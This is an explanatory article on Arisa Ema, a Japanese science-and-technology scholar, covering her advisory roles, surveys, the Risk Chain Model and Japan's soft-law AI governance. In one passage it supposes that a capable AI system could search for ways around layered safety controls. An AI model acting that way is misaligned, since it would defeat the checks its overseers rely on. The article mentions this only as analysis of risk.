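# Arisa Ema's views on AI risk and Japan's AI governance

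## Arisa Ema's career and the bodies that shape Japan's AI policy

Arisa Ema (江間有沙) is a Japanese scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. She is an associate professor at the University of Tokyo's Tokyo College and has advised the Japanese government on artificial intelligence since 2016. She sat on the council that produced the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of 2019 and joined the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, when it opened in May 2023. Later that year she joined the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Advisory Body).

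Over the same decade, Japan built its AI policy mainly through voluntary guidelines, and parliament passed an AI law only in 2025. Ema sat on panels that worked on those guidelines while also criticising, as an academic, how people discussed and built AI. It is hard to establish whether her advisory work changed her criticism.

### From surveillance to AI

Ema's online curriculum vitae, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, gives most of the dates. She earned her degrees at the University of Tokyo, and also spent a short time at the University of Sussex in 2007 and a year in Cornell's science and technology studies (STS) department from 2009. Her 2012 doctoral thesis dealt with surveillance technologies and public opinion of them when security and privacy conflict. The subject is typical of STS because it treats the people under surveillance as being as important as the technology.

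She was an assistant professor at Kyoto University's Hakubi Center from April 2012 to March 2015, then joined a University of Tokyo programme that trains science communicators. From 2018 she worked in the university's policy institutes, becoming an associate professor in April 2021, and she moved to its Tokyo College in November 2023. Since January 2017 she has also been a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, the national research institute. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa 2025), a policy paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the centre to April 2016, so Ema joined in its first year.

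In 2015 she joined the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the learned society of the country's AI researchers, which later issued ethical guidelines for its members. She stayed until 2022. She also has ties to industry. She has sat on the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2018 and on an ethics committee at the AI company ABEJA since 2019. ABEJA's chief executive now serves with her on a government panel.

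### Government panels before 2023

Ema was advising the Japanese government years before ChatGPT was released, so she was not an outside critic whose views softened after the government recruited her in response to it. In 2016, seven years before the AI Strategy Council, she was already a member of the Conference toward AI Network Society at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) and the Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society, where she served until 2017. In 2018 she joined the communications ministry's study group on AI governance and the Cabinet Office council that drafted the Social Principles. She joined a Ministry of Justice panel in 2020.

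The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries, published the Social Principles in March 2019. In Ichikawa's reading, their human-centred principle aims to stop people from abusing machines and becoming dependent on them, whereas the European Union's ethics guidelines, published the following month, stress human oversight of machines. This reading compresses both texts, but it does show that the council Ema sat on saw much of the danger in human conduct. It is unclear from the published principles how much of that view came from Ema.

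Ema began advising almost as soon as she began working on AI ethics, and she was both a critic and an adviser for most of her career. Her views may have changed over that time, but a first official role in 2023 cannot be the reason, because she was already an adviser by then.

Serving on a panel also does not guarantee influence. Ichikawa counted the sentences on governance in several AI policy documents and found that they made up 2.5 percent of Japan's AI Strategy 2022, compared with 24 percent of Britain's 2021 strategy and 65 percent of the EU's 2020 white paper. The comparison is rough because the white paper was largely a proposal for regulation, but it suggests that the people who advised on ethics before ChatGPT had a marginal role in a policy that was mostly about research and industry. By May 2023 Ema had much greater access, though her job had changed far less, and she was discussing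 AI risk at the prime minister's office with the prime minister present.

Ema served on a World Health Organization committee on AI and health from 2019 to 2021. In 2020 she joined a working group on the future of work at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The OECD's profile page, *Arisa Ema*, lists her as a member of its expert group on AI risk and accountability. According to the University of Tokyo's *Associate Professor EMA Arisa elected to the United Nations’ High-Level Advisory Body*, the UN chose her as one of 39 members, from more than 1,800 nominees in 128 countries, to make recommendations on the international governance of AI. In 2024 she joined a global commission on responsible military AI.

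### What the AI Strategy Council can and cannot do

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May 2023 at a meeting with young AI executives, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The government chose four academics including Ema, a lawyer and three company heads as members, with the engineering professor Yutaka Matsuo as chair. The council first met two days after the announcement, for 40 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). With eight experts to hear, the ministers submitted written statements.

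The council advises the government but cannot make rules or spend money. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, a one-page chart, shows the council's conclusions feeding into the government's innovation strategy, its yearly economic policy and its position in international negotiations. Ministers and officials decide which conclusions to adopt.

A separate AI Strategy Team of civil servants does much of the work. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略チーム* lists thirteen of them, from the Digital Agency, the privacy regulator and several ministries, under Hideki Murai, an adviser to the prime minister. Kishida described the team as sitting under the council, but he gave the team its orders himself at the first meeting. By the end of May the council had a "tentative summary of AI issues". The full cabinet considered that text on 8 June in its role as an innovation council, and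 the Cabinet Office's *第１６回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2023) shows that ministers did so by circulating papers rather than meeting.

Ichikawa writes that the council then "instructed" the communications ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to merge their AI guidelines. That word probably overstates the authority of the council, a panel of outside experts. The two ministries did the drafting, and in September they brought an outline back to the council, which is on the agenda in the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). By Ichikawa's account, they were also the only ministries with any real expertise in AI, and the Cabinet Office borrowed much of its staff from them.

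While on the council, Ema also belonged to the communications ministry's governance group, which was discussing the merged guidelines in June 2023, and to METI's study group on the guidelines. Any influence she had could therefore have come through the ministries' working groups as well as the council.

The AI law of 2025 changed this structure by creating an AI Strategy Headquarters, headed by the prime minister and with every minister as a member. A new expert panel first met on 19 September 2025, and Ema attended in person (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要*, 2025). The panel has sixteen members, including all eight members of the 2023 council (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*). Ema also attended its meeting of 26 June 2026, this time online (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要*, 2026). By then the panel's main business was a national AI plan. The Cabinet Office's discussion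 paper *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Takaichi telling ministers in December 2025 to carry out the plan at once and to expand it by the following summer.

Five of the old council's eight members attended its meeting on 2 June 2025 to discuss the newly passed AI law. Ema, who was a member, is not on the attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

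| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ema is an assistant professor at Kyoto University (2012–15) | Ema |
| 2015 | Ema moves to the University of Tokyo and joins the JSAI ethics committee | Ema |
| 2016 | Ema joins panels at the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office | Ema |
| January 2017 | Ema becomes a visiting researcher at RIKEN | Ema |
| March 2017 | The government announces its first AI technology strategy | Ichikawa |
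| 2018 | Ema joins the Social Principles council and the communications ministry's AI governance group | Ema |
| March 2019 | The Cabinet Office publishes the Social Principles | Ichikawa |
| January 2022 | METI issues governance guidelines that confirm the voluntary approach | Ichikawa |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Ichikawa |
| May 2023 | The AI Strategy Council first meets, with Ema as a member; the G7 launches the Hiroshima AI Process, its effort on rules for advanced AI | Cabinet Office, Ichikawa |
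| Late 2023 | Ema joins the UN Advisory Body | University of Tokyo |
| February 2024 | The government opens the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) | Ichikawa |
| April 2024 | The two ministries publish the merged AI Guidelines for Business | Ichikawa |
| September 2024 | The UN Advisory Body's final report comes out before the UN's Summit of the Future | University of Tokyo |
| May 2025 | Parliament passes the AI law | Cabinet Office |
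| September 2025 | The new expert panel first meets, with Ema as a member | Cabinet Office |
| April 2026 | The Cabinet Office puts forward a paper on revising the national AI plan | Cabinet Office |
| June 2026 | The expert panel holds its sixth meeting; Ema attends online | Cabinet Office |

### Soft law, hard law and catastrophic risk

Hard law is binding legislation. Soft law consists of guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty, so it works only if companies choose to follow it. Ichikawa gives the usual Japanese case for soft law: statutes are slow to change, Japan's legal system makes it difficult to enact rules before any harm has occurred, and rigid rules hold back innovation. The same paper acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors ignore them. Soft law may work in Japan because most large businesses there treat government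 guidance as something they should follow.

The two categories are less distinct in practice. The AI law of 2025 has no penalties, so passing a law is not by itself a move to hard law. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 24 回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 20 回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023) records that an official named Takamura told members at a June 2023 meeting that the government had not given up on binding rules.

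Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including through loss of human control over AI. The term is broader than existential risk, which is the threat to humanity's survival. Ichikawa associates existential risk with fears about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and distinguishes it from "real social risks" such as threats to safety or human rights. Ichikawa argues that the Japanese public worries much less about AGI than Western publics do, and attributes the difference to Shinto, Buddhism and a popular culture full of friendly robots. This may be right about the public, though an explanation based on religion is hard to test, but it is a poor guide to what individual experts think. At the same June 2023 meeting, a member named Yamakawa raised the danger of AGI and asked how Japan should respond internationally if someone built it abroad. Takamura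 answered that the ministry wanted to publish something first, in a rush if necessary, rather than worry too far ahead.

Ema's position is best compared across three periods: before ChatGPT, during the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and early 2024, and since then. The same three questions apply to each:

- What counts as a risk?
- Who should control it, and by how binding a rule?
- What weight does catastrophic risk deserve?

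The answers can change independently. Someone may come to favour firmer rules because of fraud or deepfakes while still giving little thought to loss of control, or may take loss of control seriously but think a national statute is the wrong tool for it.

### Whose words the sources contain

Papers and interviews under Ema's name are the best evidence of her views, or at least of what she was willing to say in public. This is slightly less clear for co-authored work such as the Risk Chain Model, a method she developed with Takashi Matsumoto for tracing how risk factors in an AI service link up.

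A committee's report shows what its members could agree on. Ema may have fought for any given sentence in a text by the 39 members of the UN Advisory Body, let it pass, or argued against it and lost. Government policy is an even less direct guide to her views, because ministers can depart from an adviser's text.

The minutes need the most care because the Cabinet Office published the council's first discussion without speakers' names. Some remarks still contain clues to who made them. In one, a member mentions having taken a company public eighteen years earlier, which fits the president of the hosting company Sakura Internet and none of the academics. The remarks also seem to follow the order of the membership list, in which Ema comes first after the chair. The opening remarks describe AI as a debate about social values and what kind of society people want to live in, and include a request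 for the general public to take part. They sound like an STS scholar and are probably Ema's, but this is a guess from position and tone, so it cannot support an argument that Ema did or did not change her mind.

Minutes that name speakers can also be incomplete. The communications ministry's record of June 2023 names speakers and lists Ema as present, but attributes no remarks to her. This is weak evidence about her opinions, since the ministry printed only the main exchanges and planned to continue the discussion by mailing list. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025), which covers the new panel's meeting of 4 November 2025, is more useful because it includes a block of comments under Ema's name. It is still an official summary, so the substance of the comments can be attributed to her, but the wording may be the note-taker's.

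## Ema's position before ChatGPT: AI risk depends on how society uses it

Between 2014 and 2022, Ema argued that the harm an AI system does depends largely on the people who build, sell and use it. In a May 2017 talk at JSAI's annual conference, she said that people who expect AI and robots to solve social problems and people who expect them to create new ones are both right, because technology and society shape each other. She concluded that people should decide what kind of society they want to live in and design the technology to suit it. She introduces this as a basic idea in JSAI's English report of the session, and adds in the Japanese report, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), that she takes it to be common ground.

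Hardly anyone would disagree with this view in general terms, but it has practical consequences. A program that ranks job applicants may do little harm in one personnel department and discriminate in another, so testing the software alone cannot establish that it is safe. It also matters who chooses the data and the purpose, because those choices affect who suffers from the errors. Forecasts of the year machines will overtake humans leave out the choices people make along the way.

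### The study group and the meetings abroad

In 2014, the cover of JSAI's journal caused a controversy over gender. Ema said in a 2020 interview with the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada that JSAI set up its ethics committee afterward. The controversy also prompted her and her colleagues to found an interdisciplinary group called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR). Her work on AI ethics therefore grew out of a dispute over a journal cover rather than a technical failure.

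AIR later wrote a technology assessment, a study of a technology's likely effects on society, for the library of Japan's parliament. Ema and Hattori (2018) published the English edition, which includes case studies based on interviews.

Ema also brought foreign debates to Japan. In 2017 she and the science writer Katsue Nagakura organised discussion of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document from the international engineers' association IEEE. More than 150 people had worked on it, according to the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017), and it was meant to guide designers and lead to technical standards. *Design dialogue and community to discuss IEEE “Ethically Aligned Design”* (Ema, Nagakura and Kudo, 2018) describes IEEE's aim as getting past excessive fear and excessive expectations of AI and so increasing innovation. Ema and her co-organisers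 thought the document worth a series of six workshops, though this doesn't show that they endorsed it.

Her reports for the Japanese business press in 2017 and 2018 covered the drafting of ethics guides around the world, Singapore's strategy on AI ethics, and a symposium in Brazil. The headline of the Brazil report was a warning against letting AI amplify exclusion and discrimination. She also wrote about the scandal over AI weapons at KAIST, a leading South Korean university. With both weapons and discrimination, people can do great harm using AI that works exactly as they intended.

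### The stakeholder survey of 2015 and 2016

In a 2016 conference paper, *Relationships between humans and machines*, Ema criticized other researchers' surveys about AI. These surveys, including one by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, mostly defined AI as a machine that equals or surpasses human intelligence. No such machine existed, so the researchers asked when it might arrive or whether it should take over people's jobs. Ema called this approach technologically determinist, meaning that it treats technology as following its own course while society merely receives it. She proposed asking *how* machines would take over tasks instead of when.

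AIR and an institute of the Japan Science and Technology Agency then ran a survey along these lines. The questionnaire avoided the term "artificial intelligence". It described "intelligent machines and systems" through examples such as self-driving cars, automated medical diagnosis and phone apps that give advice on decisions. Respondents considered eight activities over the next ten years: driving, childcare, elder care, life choices, health, creative work, disaster prevention and military activity. For each they chose one of five answers:

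- humans alone should do it
- humans should lead and use the machine as a tool
- the machine should lead while humans supervise it
- people should leave it almost entirely to the machine
- don't know

The first wave, in December 2015, collected usable answers from 801 specialists: 110 AI researchers, 112 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 79 people in policy and research funding, 45 science fiction writers and other creative workers, and 455 other scientists and engineers. A polling company added answers from 500 members of the public. A second wave in February 2016 reached another 500 people, including company AI researchers, lawyers, civil servants, journalists and religious workers.

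The groups disagreed most about driving. About one in ten members of the public would leave it entirely to machines, compared with about four in ten AI researchers and creative workers. The public was also the most likely to choose humans alone for every activity. The creative workers tended to hand over more than the AI researchers, which supports Ema's decision to include them. Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) had argued in *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* that science fiction belonged in the survey because many AI researchers say it influenced their work.

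Across the groups, people were more willing to leave driving, disaster prevention and military activity to AI than creative work or decisions about jobs and marriage. Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016), in *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, took this to mean that people accept AI more easily where society has to agree on its use than where the choice is personal. That interpretation is plausible, but the military question grouped combat and spying with rescue and aid distribution, so the answers provide very little evidence about support for autonomous weapons.

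The exact percentages are not very reliable either. The researchers found their specialists through mailing lists, Facebook groups and leaflets, and most were men. The averages also left out "don't know" answers, which 10 to 15 percent of the public gave but few specialists did. Still, the 30-point gap on driving is large enough to take seriously, and it supports Ema's practical point that AI researchers' views are a poor guide to what everybody else will accept.

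### The JSAI Ethical Guidelines

Ema had been on JSAI's ethics committee for about two years when the society published its Ethical Guidelines in February 2017. The committee had drafted a code in the first half of 2016, taken comments online and at an open meeting that June, and revised it by December. The committee's chair was Yutaka Matsuo, who later chaired the AI Strategy Council.

The first eight of the nine articles concern researchers' conduct, including their duties to contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, be fair, maintain security and communicate with society. In its covering statement, JSAI (2017) described the purpose as "expressing what is obvious", that its members work for the benefit of society, so that a dialogue with the public could begin. The guidelines were a very weak form of soft law. The committee had no immediate plan to check papers or research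 projects against them, but it left open a practical process later if most members and the public wanted one.

Article 9 requires AI itself to follow the other articles "in the same manner as the members of the JSAI" if it is to become a member or "quasi-member" of society. Matsuo told the May 2017 meeting that high-level AI did not exist yet but should abide by the guidelines once researchers created it. The committee was more tentative in its statement. It compared the article to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, mentioned the friendly robots of Japanese comics and the European debate on legal personhood for robots, and explained that the article was meant to start a discussion about what it would mean for AI to comply.

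Article 9 is the closest the guidelines come to the problem of keeping very capable AI under control. It describes what a future machine ought to do, but the guidelines include no method for making a machine do it or for checking that it has.

Ema's own contribution to the meeting was to sort the field. She distinguished three things that people mean by ethics in this area:

- *Research ethics* covers scientists' social responsibility and misconduct, and applies to any science.
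- *AI ethics* covers the principles for developing AI and its legal, economic and social effects.
- *Ethical AI* means AI that itself behaves morally, which raises questions about rights, autonomy and the relationship between people and machines.

She placed the JSAI guidelines mostly under research ethics, with Article 9 under ethical AI. The documents from IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, dealt broadly with AI ethics and also touched on ethical AI, including AGI. She concluded that the further a document went beyond research ethics, the more non-engineers had to take part. In the talk, she neither endorsed nor criticised Article 9, and the record does not show how much of the guidelines she wrote.

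### What Ema criticised, and whether she was a critic

By 2020, Ema's criticism was more pointed. In the APF Canada interview, she said that Japanese interest in AI centred on economic innovation and that attention to inclusion and sustainability was still weak, even though the government's Social Principles listed both in their basic philosophy. She was also criticising the council that wrote the principles, on which she had sat. Women made up 13.8 percent of its members, compared with 43.1 percent of those who wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines.

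Ema described such biases as a social problem that Japan had to tackle, and did not blame AI for the imbalance. She pointed out that Japan ranked lowest in the G7 in the *Global Gender Gap Report 2020*. The percentages do not show that a more balanced committee would have written different principles, and she did not argue in the interview that it would have. She returned to the subject in February 2021, when she opened a JSAI symposium on diversity among AI researchers by linking that diversity to the fairness of AI.

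In the interview, Ema described two incidents from 2019 that fit her general view. In the first, a recruitment company sold students' data to client companies. In the second, a University of Tokyo academic who also ran an AI company tweeted racist remarks about its hiring policy, then claimed that machine learning had generated them. Three academic machine-learning communities responded with a statement that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions.

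Ema was concerned about harm to society as a whole, as well as unfair treatment of individuals. She told APF Canada that facial recognition and deepfakes posed "unprecedented challenges for democratic systems", a threat that doesn't depend on AI escaping human control. She named AI and democracy as the subject she most wanted to work on with Canada.

Ema can fairly be called a critic, since she objected to the priorities of Japanese AI policy and the make-up of its committees, but she was not hostile to the technology. She had ties to the AI industry, and the survey papers conclude that knowing how groups differ will help to bring AI into use. Her illustrated book of 2021 introduced general readers to AI and society. The headline of an interview about the book equated thinking about AI with thinking about the society one wants to live in, which is almost exactly what she had told JSAI four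 years earlier. That December she wrote an essay for the Japanese edition of *WIRED*, titled with the question of who puts AI ethics into practice, and how. Editors often write headlines, but she had already worked on this question in detail.

### The Risk Chain Model

*RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020) starts from the failings of ethical guidelines. Different guidelines define terms such as "transparency" differently, and a company that uses one as a checklist may overlook the risks that matter most for its own service. In Japan, one firm often supplies the data, another builds the model and a third runs the service, so no single firm sees the whole problem.

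Takashi Matsumoto worked at the accounting firm Deloitte, and the method resembles an audit. The paper compares it to the controls that Japanese companies use against fictitious sales. A company checks the customer's credit, confirms the delivery, has the customer inspect the bill and then verifies the money still owed. A fraud has to get past all four checks, though any one of them may fail.

The model first sorts risk factors, or things that can go wrong, into three layers. The first is the AI system, including its data and computing environment, where one risk factor is unbalanced data. The second is the service provider, including its code of conduct, operations and communication with users. The third is the people who operate the service directly, including their understanding, behavior and work setting. One risk factor in this layer is trusting the machine too much.

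The people involved then write risk scenarios, drawing on guidelines, past incidents and discussion among staff from different departments. They rank these by likely impact and probability. For each important scenario, they identify the contributing factors and connect them in the order they come into play to form a risk chain. The chain often runs from the AI system through the provider to the user, but it can start elsewhere or branch. The last step is to choose controls. Matsumoto and Ema do not expect a company to act on every link, but say it should prefer controls that reduce the risk a lot and are cheap and easy to run.

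### A worked example: screening job applicants

The paper's example is an imaginary global firm, Company A, whose AI reads job application forms and recommends a pass or a fail. The AI was trained on past forms and the personnel department's decisions on them. It highlights the keywords that influenced its recommendation, which a recruiter consults before making a decision. The head of personnel then approves the decision. The AI is retrained every day, but a new version is put into use only if it scores at least 70 percent in testing.

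Matsumoto and Ema list seven scenarios, including leaks of personal data and a recruiter who works out which phrases the AI likes and sells them. They put first the danger that the AI misjudges people of a particular country, region, race, gender or age. Its chain has eleven links:

| Layer | Factor | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Data balance | Adjust the proportions in the training data, such as men to women |
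| AI system | Generalisation | Remove gender, nationality and similar features from the model |
| AI system | Interpretability | Show how much each feature counted |
| AI system | Traceability | Keep comparisons of results between groups, and the grounds for each verdict |
| Service provider | Fairness | List the points where unfairness may arise and tell those involved |
| Service provider | Transparency | Tell recruiters if the AI tends to mark down a group |
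| Service provider | Consensus | Agree with recruiters on accuracy, precautions and responsibility |
| User | Human autonomy | Decide not to rely too heavily on the AI |
| User | Expectation | Check the accuracy and the warnings |
| User | Controllability | Settle who has authority over the final decision |
| User | Proper use | Check the final decision for discrimination |

The paper leaves the choice among these to the company, but its figures suggest where to start. Company A judges the AI by its *precision*, the share of applicants it passes who later receive job offers, and aims for 70 percent. It does not measure how many good applicants the AI turns away, because it lacks the data. Suppose the AI passes 50 men and no women, and 35 of the men get offers. Its precision is 35/50, so it meets the 70 percent target even though it rejected every woman.

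Removing gender from the model may not help much, since the name of a women's college on the form could still reveal it. Comparing pass rates between men and women would expose the problem at once and takes little effort. But the comparison changes nothing unless the provider tells the recruiters the result and somebody has authority to overrule the AI. These conditions depend on different people, and checking only the software would miss them.

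The method is good at finding harms that someone can describe in advance and that arise between the software, the company and the staff. But it has no layer for applicants. The users here are the recruiters, and Matsumoto and Ema recommend dialogue between providers, developers and users. An applicant the AI wrongly rejected would have to rely on one of them to raise the matter.

Matsumoto and Ema acknowledge other limits. Companies need to withstand unforeseen risks, which is a matter for the whole organisation, and society has to discuss how much risk is acceptable. They think third-party evaluation needs to be considered for transport, infrastructure, medicine and public institutions.

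The model is poorly suited to catastrophic risk because it treats the AI as a component that may be faulty. Several imperfect controls offer good protection when they fail for unrelated reasons, but much less when a capable system can look for a way around all of them. A company could still put losing control of the system at the top of its list of scenarios, since the paper mentions uncontrollable accidents. The model also examines one service at a time, so it would miss harm that builds up across thousands of services, even if each service is tolerable by itself.

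### The objection from more capable systems

Someone who worries about loss of control could accept everything Ema said about hiring and still think she was focused on the wrong risk. A diverse team might build a very capable system for a good purpose, train its users well, and still lose control of it. Committees also have limited time, and meetings about biased recruitment leave less of it for discussing loss of control. Past incidents are one of the Risk Chain Model's main sources of scenarios, but if the first serious incident is irreversible, nobody will be able to learn from it.

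Ema's work of these years comes closest to a reply in her 2016 complaint about technological determinism. Applied to this case, it would mean that people have many chances to prevent a dangerous machine, because companies have to pay for it, governments have to permit it, and somebody has to connect it to important systems. This is a good answer to fatalism but a weaker one to people who fear loss of control, since they also believe that human choices matter and want to make them early for that reason.

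The survey had the same weakness. Respondents could choose to let a machine lead under human supervision, but the questionnaire presupposed that the supervision would work. Ema and her co-authors also set human-level AI aside, partly because machines could not yet think and learn as humans do. That was a reasonable justification in 2016, but it would hold only as long as machines lacked those abilities.

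In Ema's defence, the harms she wrote about were already happening, and committees could do something about them. She didn't dismiss the longer-term questions either, since her 2017 scheme has a place for AGI, but she did very little with that part of it.

### Ema's answers as of 2022

Ema thought the risks of AI came mainly from what people and organisations do with it, or fail to notice when they use it. These risks were discrimination, misuse of data, excessive trust in AI outputs, and damage to democracy through deepfakes and facial recognition.

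In Ema's view, service providers, developers and users should share the work of controlling AI risks, and the wider public should help decide which risks are acceptable. The controls in the Risk Chain Model are voluntary, and its firmest proposal is to consider outside evaluation in high-risk fields. Ema was not calling for a statute, but her criticism of checklists shows that she was not content with guidelines either.

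Before ChatGPT, Ema gave very little weight to the catastrophic risk of losing control of AI. Sustained attention to that risk after 2022 would therefore be new. Stronger warnings about deepfakes would not by themselves mean that she had changed her mind, because she already took harm to a whole society seriously when it came through democratic institutions.

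## Ema's position on generative AI in 2023 and early 2024

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ema wrote a memo on how she thought Japan should discuss it. The memo was for the AI Strategy Council's second meeting, on 26 May 2023, to which six of the eight members brought papers of their own. She mostly listed issues for the council to sort out and only hinted at the answers she expected.

### The memo of 26 May 2023

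The memo opens with a table of AI governance since 2016, in which Ema underlined hard law. Every Japanese entry is a guideline or a set of principles. The only binding instruments are the European Commission's AI regulation and a treaty at the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, and both were still drafts. Ema then asked whether generative AI raised anything that the existing principles did not cover. She wrote that Japan had to build on that earlier work if it wanted to contribute to the international debate.

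She proposed that the council start by defining AI, generative AI and large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and explaining how they relate to one another. She also proposed that it look separately at each kind of content and at the design of user interfaces.

To find out what was specific to the new systems, Ema suggested collecting real uses and guidelines from Japan and abroad and checking them against the existing principles. Her example in the memo was a shift in the debate. Discussion of AI that recognises or predicts things had stressed fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, while discussion of generative and conversational AI focused more on copyright, false information, personal dignity, emotional manipulation and dependence on machines.

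Manipulation and dependence are easy to miss when auditing a system against the older principles of accuracy, privacy and fairness. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening may stop seeing his friends because of it, even if the chatbot tells him nothing false, leaks none of his data and treats him as it treats everyone else.

Ema wanted the council to group the people involved by role, industry and job, and to give each group measures it could consult, especially guides for assessing its own risks. She proposed closer work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), where she already sat on a working group, because they could collect cases and suggest measures. She also wanted governance to include responses to incidents and crises, redress, and better AI literacy among developers, providers and users.

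Self-assessment works well when a company wants to find problems, but a chatbot company may earn more the longer a lonely man keeps talking, so it may not want to find them. A right to redress could give the company a reason to look, but Ema did not write who would grant that right or under what law.

Ema did not mention loss of human control over AI or human extinction in the memo. These risks were already under public discussion, since the Future of Life Institute had called in March for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But the widely signed statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war came out four days after the memo. The memo is also short and deals with how people were using generative AI that spring. Her decision not to raise these risks with the council is some evidence of her priorities, but it shows very little about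 whether she thought the danger was real.

### What had changed since March

Two months earlier, Ema had published a working paper on AI governance, *AIガバナンスの課題と展望*, in which she did not discuss generative AI. She already treated the relationship between people and machines as one of three main problems, but she focused on how to divide work between them. She wrote that people should be able to supervise and override AI that supports a decision, and that they can still monitor AI that acts by itself, check its results or pause it. The closest she came to discussing emotional manipulation was a passage on hybrid warfare, in which attackers deceive people through conversation. By May she was also asking how ordinary conversations with machines affect people.

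In the working paper, Ema also explained why she favoured flexible rules. Software companies release a product early and correct it later, a habit she described as "perpetual beta", while people in medicine and transport test first because mistakes there can kill. Legislators are too slow to keep up with software, but a law that changed all the time would be impractical for the companies that have to comply with it. She concluded that non-binding frameworks and tools were one way to deal with fast-moving technology, and she mentioned the EU's binding proposal without objecting to it.

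Ema acknowledged that this approach had drawbacks. Companies face so many competing methods that they struggle to choose one. A large firm can afford internal auditors and a complaints desk, but a start-up may not be able to, and it might be tempted to deny that its product uses AI. She therefore wanted methods that work across companies and borders.

Ema's team at the University of Tokyo interviewed nearly 40 experts and held a two-day workshop before publishing recommendations for the G7 summit. While agreeing on the wording, the participants added "as far as possible" in two places. Ema recorded this as an example of how people reach agreement when no country can impose its values on another.

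### Other priorities in the same meeting

The Cabinet Office's minutes of the second meeting, *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), again omit the speakers' names. The first remarks follow Ema's memo point by point, including its contrast between older and generative AI, so they are almost certainly hers. The speaker acknowledged that emotional manipulation and dependence were not new problems, but thought they now mattered enough to discuss adding them to the guidelines. She also pointed out that assessing an impact and acting on it are separate steps, which is a fair warning about relying on self-assessment.

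The economist Shinichi Yamaguchi had a different main worry. In his slides, he called generative AI an excellent tool but warned that anyone could now make deepfakes or run an influence operation. In the minutes, a speaker whose remarks match the slides ranked disinformation as the biggest risk and cited a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that had briefly pushed down share prices that week. The speaker opposed starting with strong regulation, arguing that it would hamper legitimate uses and drive misuse out of sight. He preferred strict use of existing law, minimal new rules and software that detects AI-generated content.

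Ema also listed false information, but the two described different kinds of harm. Disinformation campaigns need someone who intends to deceive, while dependence can develop even when the company, the user and the software all behave as expected, and detection software does not prevent it.

Other members put industry first. In his slides, Kunihiro Tanaka, president of Sakura Internet, argued that Japan needed its own AI because growing use of foreign systems would widen its trade deficit. Unsigned remarks include a similar complaint that each ChatGPT subscription sends 20 dollars a month abroad, and a vision of Japan as a fourth pole beside Europe, the United States and China.

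Several speakers asked for more computing power. One wanted Japan to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, partly so that Japanese researchers could understand how such systems work. That knowledge would help with technical safety, but a Japanese chatbot can encourage users to depend on it as easily as an American one can.

One speaker, whose concerns resembled a lawyer's, called the choice between hard and soft law unproductive and asked how the government would enforce any rule it made. Nobody in the published remarks raised loss of control. The last speaker, probably Yutaka Matsuo, the chair, came closest by asking for arrangements to handle risks that were still unknown.

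### What the council kept

The members then spent two hours in private settling the wording of their joint paper, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), the tentative summary that ministers considered in June. The paper includes most of Ema's procedural ideas, but its list of risks omits her most distinctive concerns.

| Ema's memo | The joint paper |
|---|---|
| Build on existing principles | Keeps the existing strategy and principles, and proposes revising the guidelines |
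| Divide tasks by role | Uses the same division into developers, providers and users |
| Help people assess their own risks | Puts self-assessment first, with a wider framework if necessary |
| Work with the OECD and GPAI | Includes both, plus the G7 and the standards body ISO |
| Improve literacy | Includes it for schools and for all generations |
| Copyright and false information | Both are among the seven main risks |
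| Dignity, emotional manipulation and dependence | None is among the seven main risks |
| Incident response and redress | Mentions emergencies such as the failure of an AI platform, but no redress scheme |

The other five risks are leaks of confidential or personal data, easier crime, more sophisticated cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in schools, and unemployment. Bias by gender, race or region, which had been central to Ema's earlier work, appears in a single sentence under disinformation, where the members described it as an issue that deserved attention but gave no examples.

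Much of the rest concerns growth. The council asked for public support for computing power and data, and warned that failing to use AI was itself a risk. It also wanted new technology to solve problems caused by new technology, as spam filters had done for email. The council went further than Ema's memo in one respect, suggesting that the government consider third-party certification and audits.

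This comparison cannot measure Ema's influence. Officials and members had already prepared a draft from the members' earlier opinions, so any of them may have supplied the shared points.

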